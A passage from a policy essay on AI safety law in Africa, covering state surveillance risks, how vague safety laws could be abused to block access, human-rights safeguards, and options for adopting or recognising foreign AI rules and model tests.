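Surveillance is also well documented. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan officials read the messages of the opposition politician Bobi Wine, which Huawei denied. Ugandan police said in 2020 that they had used Huawei's cameras and facial recognition to find people after protests over Wine's arrest. Chatbot conversations would give such agencies even more information, because people ask chatbots about their health, faith and politics. If a state required developers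 to store these conversations locally in the name of sovereignty, its police could easily obtain them.

None of the African cases involved an AI safety law, since hardly any exist. China's 2023 rules on generative AI show how one could work. They include ordinary protections, such as respect for privacy, but also require services to uphold "core socialist values". Kenya's bill has no such clause, but a minister could try to stretch its ban on systems that "pose severe threats" to cover a chatbot that answers questions about election fraud.

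Foreign governments also use the word "sovereignty" for their own purposes. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI and promoted its own version of "real AI sovereignty", which involves American technology, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Refusing to pass AI safety laws would do little to prevent repression. Uganda used its telecoms regulator to cut off the internet without an AI law. A vague safety law is dangerous mainly because it gives officials a respectable reason to block access and makes the block easier to defend in court. A law that grants only narrow powers can avoid most of this danger.

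The body that supervises the African Charter proposed general safeguards in its 2019 declaration on freedom of expression. States should limit expression only through clear laws, for a legitimate aim and no more than necessary. They should not shut down the internet, and they need an independent court's approval before monitoring someone's communications. The declaration isn't a treaty, but African judges can use it to interpret the Charter.

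Musoni and Mabika's rights assessments would add a check on facial recognition before police start using it. Foreign rules can also help. The EU's act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crime and an exemption for national security. But a government could easily copy the act's penalties for companies and leave out its limits on police, so civil society groups should look at what a copied bill omits.

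An African safety law could apply the same principles by listing the dangerous abilities it covers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and excluding lawful speech. It could require a court order to block a model and deny testers access to users' conversations. The regulator should also be separate from the police, unlike Ethiopia's AI Institute, whose founding regulation directs it both to regulate private AI research and to help law enforcement with AI-enabled crime, according to Yilma and Wodajo. The draft law would extend the institute's regulatory powers and add criminal penalties.

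### Choices between copying and starting afresh

African governments can combine foreign and local rules in several ways. Each depends on assumptions that a parliament should check first.

| Choice | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a foreign core and add local tests | Developers show that they meet, for example, the EU's duties on models; local testers add language and working conditions | The foreign rule stays strong, developers share their documents, and the country has some testers |
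| Regulate use but not models | Hospitals, banks and ministries must check the systems they use | Harm comes through organisations that inspectors can find, and other countries control the most dangerous models |
| Recognise foreign tests on conditions | The regulator accepts a foreign body's result if it meets published criteria | The foreign body is competent and independent, and will share enough detail |

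A country that bases its law on foreign rules has to decide what happens when those rules change. If Ghana's act referred to the EU's duties "as amended", the EU could weaken Ghanaian law by amending its own. If the act referred to the 2026 text, Ghanaian law would not keep up with changes in the technology. Ghana could instead let its regulator accept each EU change after a short public consultation.

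The most useful local addition may be a duty to report incidents. A developer that has to report an incident to the EU or California could send a copy of the report to any African country where the model is used, with little extra work. The duty would not help with an open-weight model whose developer has no business in Africa and no interest in cooperating.

Regulating only how models are used suits a country that has working health and banking regulators but no one who can test a frontier model. The Brookings proposal to reform data laws is a version of this approach, since most countries already have such laws. Regulating use does nothing about an attacker abroad, and it leaves a small clinic responsible for a model it cannot inspect. It makes most sense if the government believes that American, European and Chinese authorities will keep the most dangerous models under control, though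 the White House accord is weak evidence for that because it is voluntary.

Under conditional recognition, an African regulator could accept a foreign test result only if the tester published its method, tested the same version of the model that local people use, and had no financial tie to the developer. The regulator could also require a new test after a major update. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 might qualify as evidence about cyberattacks, because the two governments published it and the weights are a fixed file. The confidential American reviews would not qualify. If Kenya and Rwanda published the same conditions, foreign testing bodies would know what to release, and other African countries could adopt the conditions without running tests themselves.
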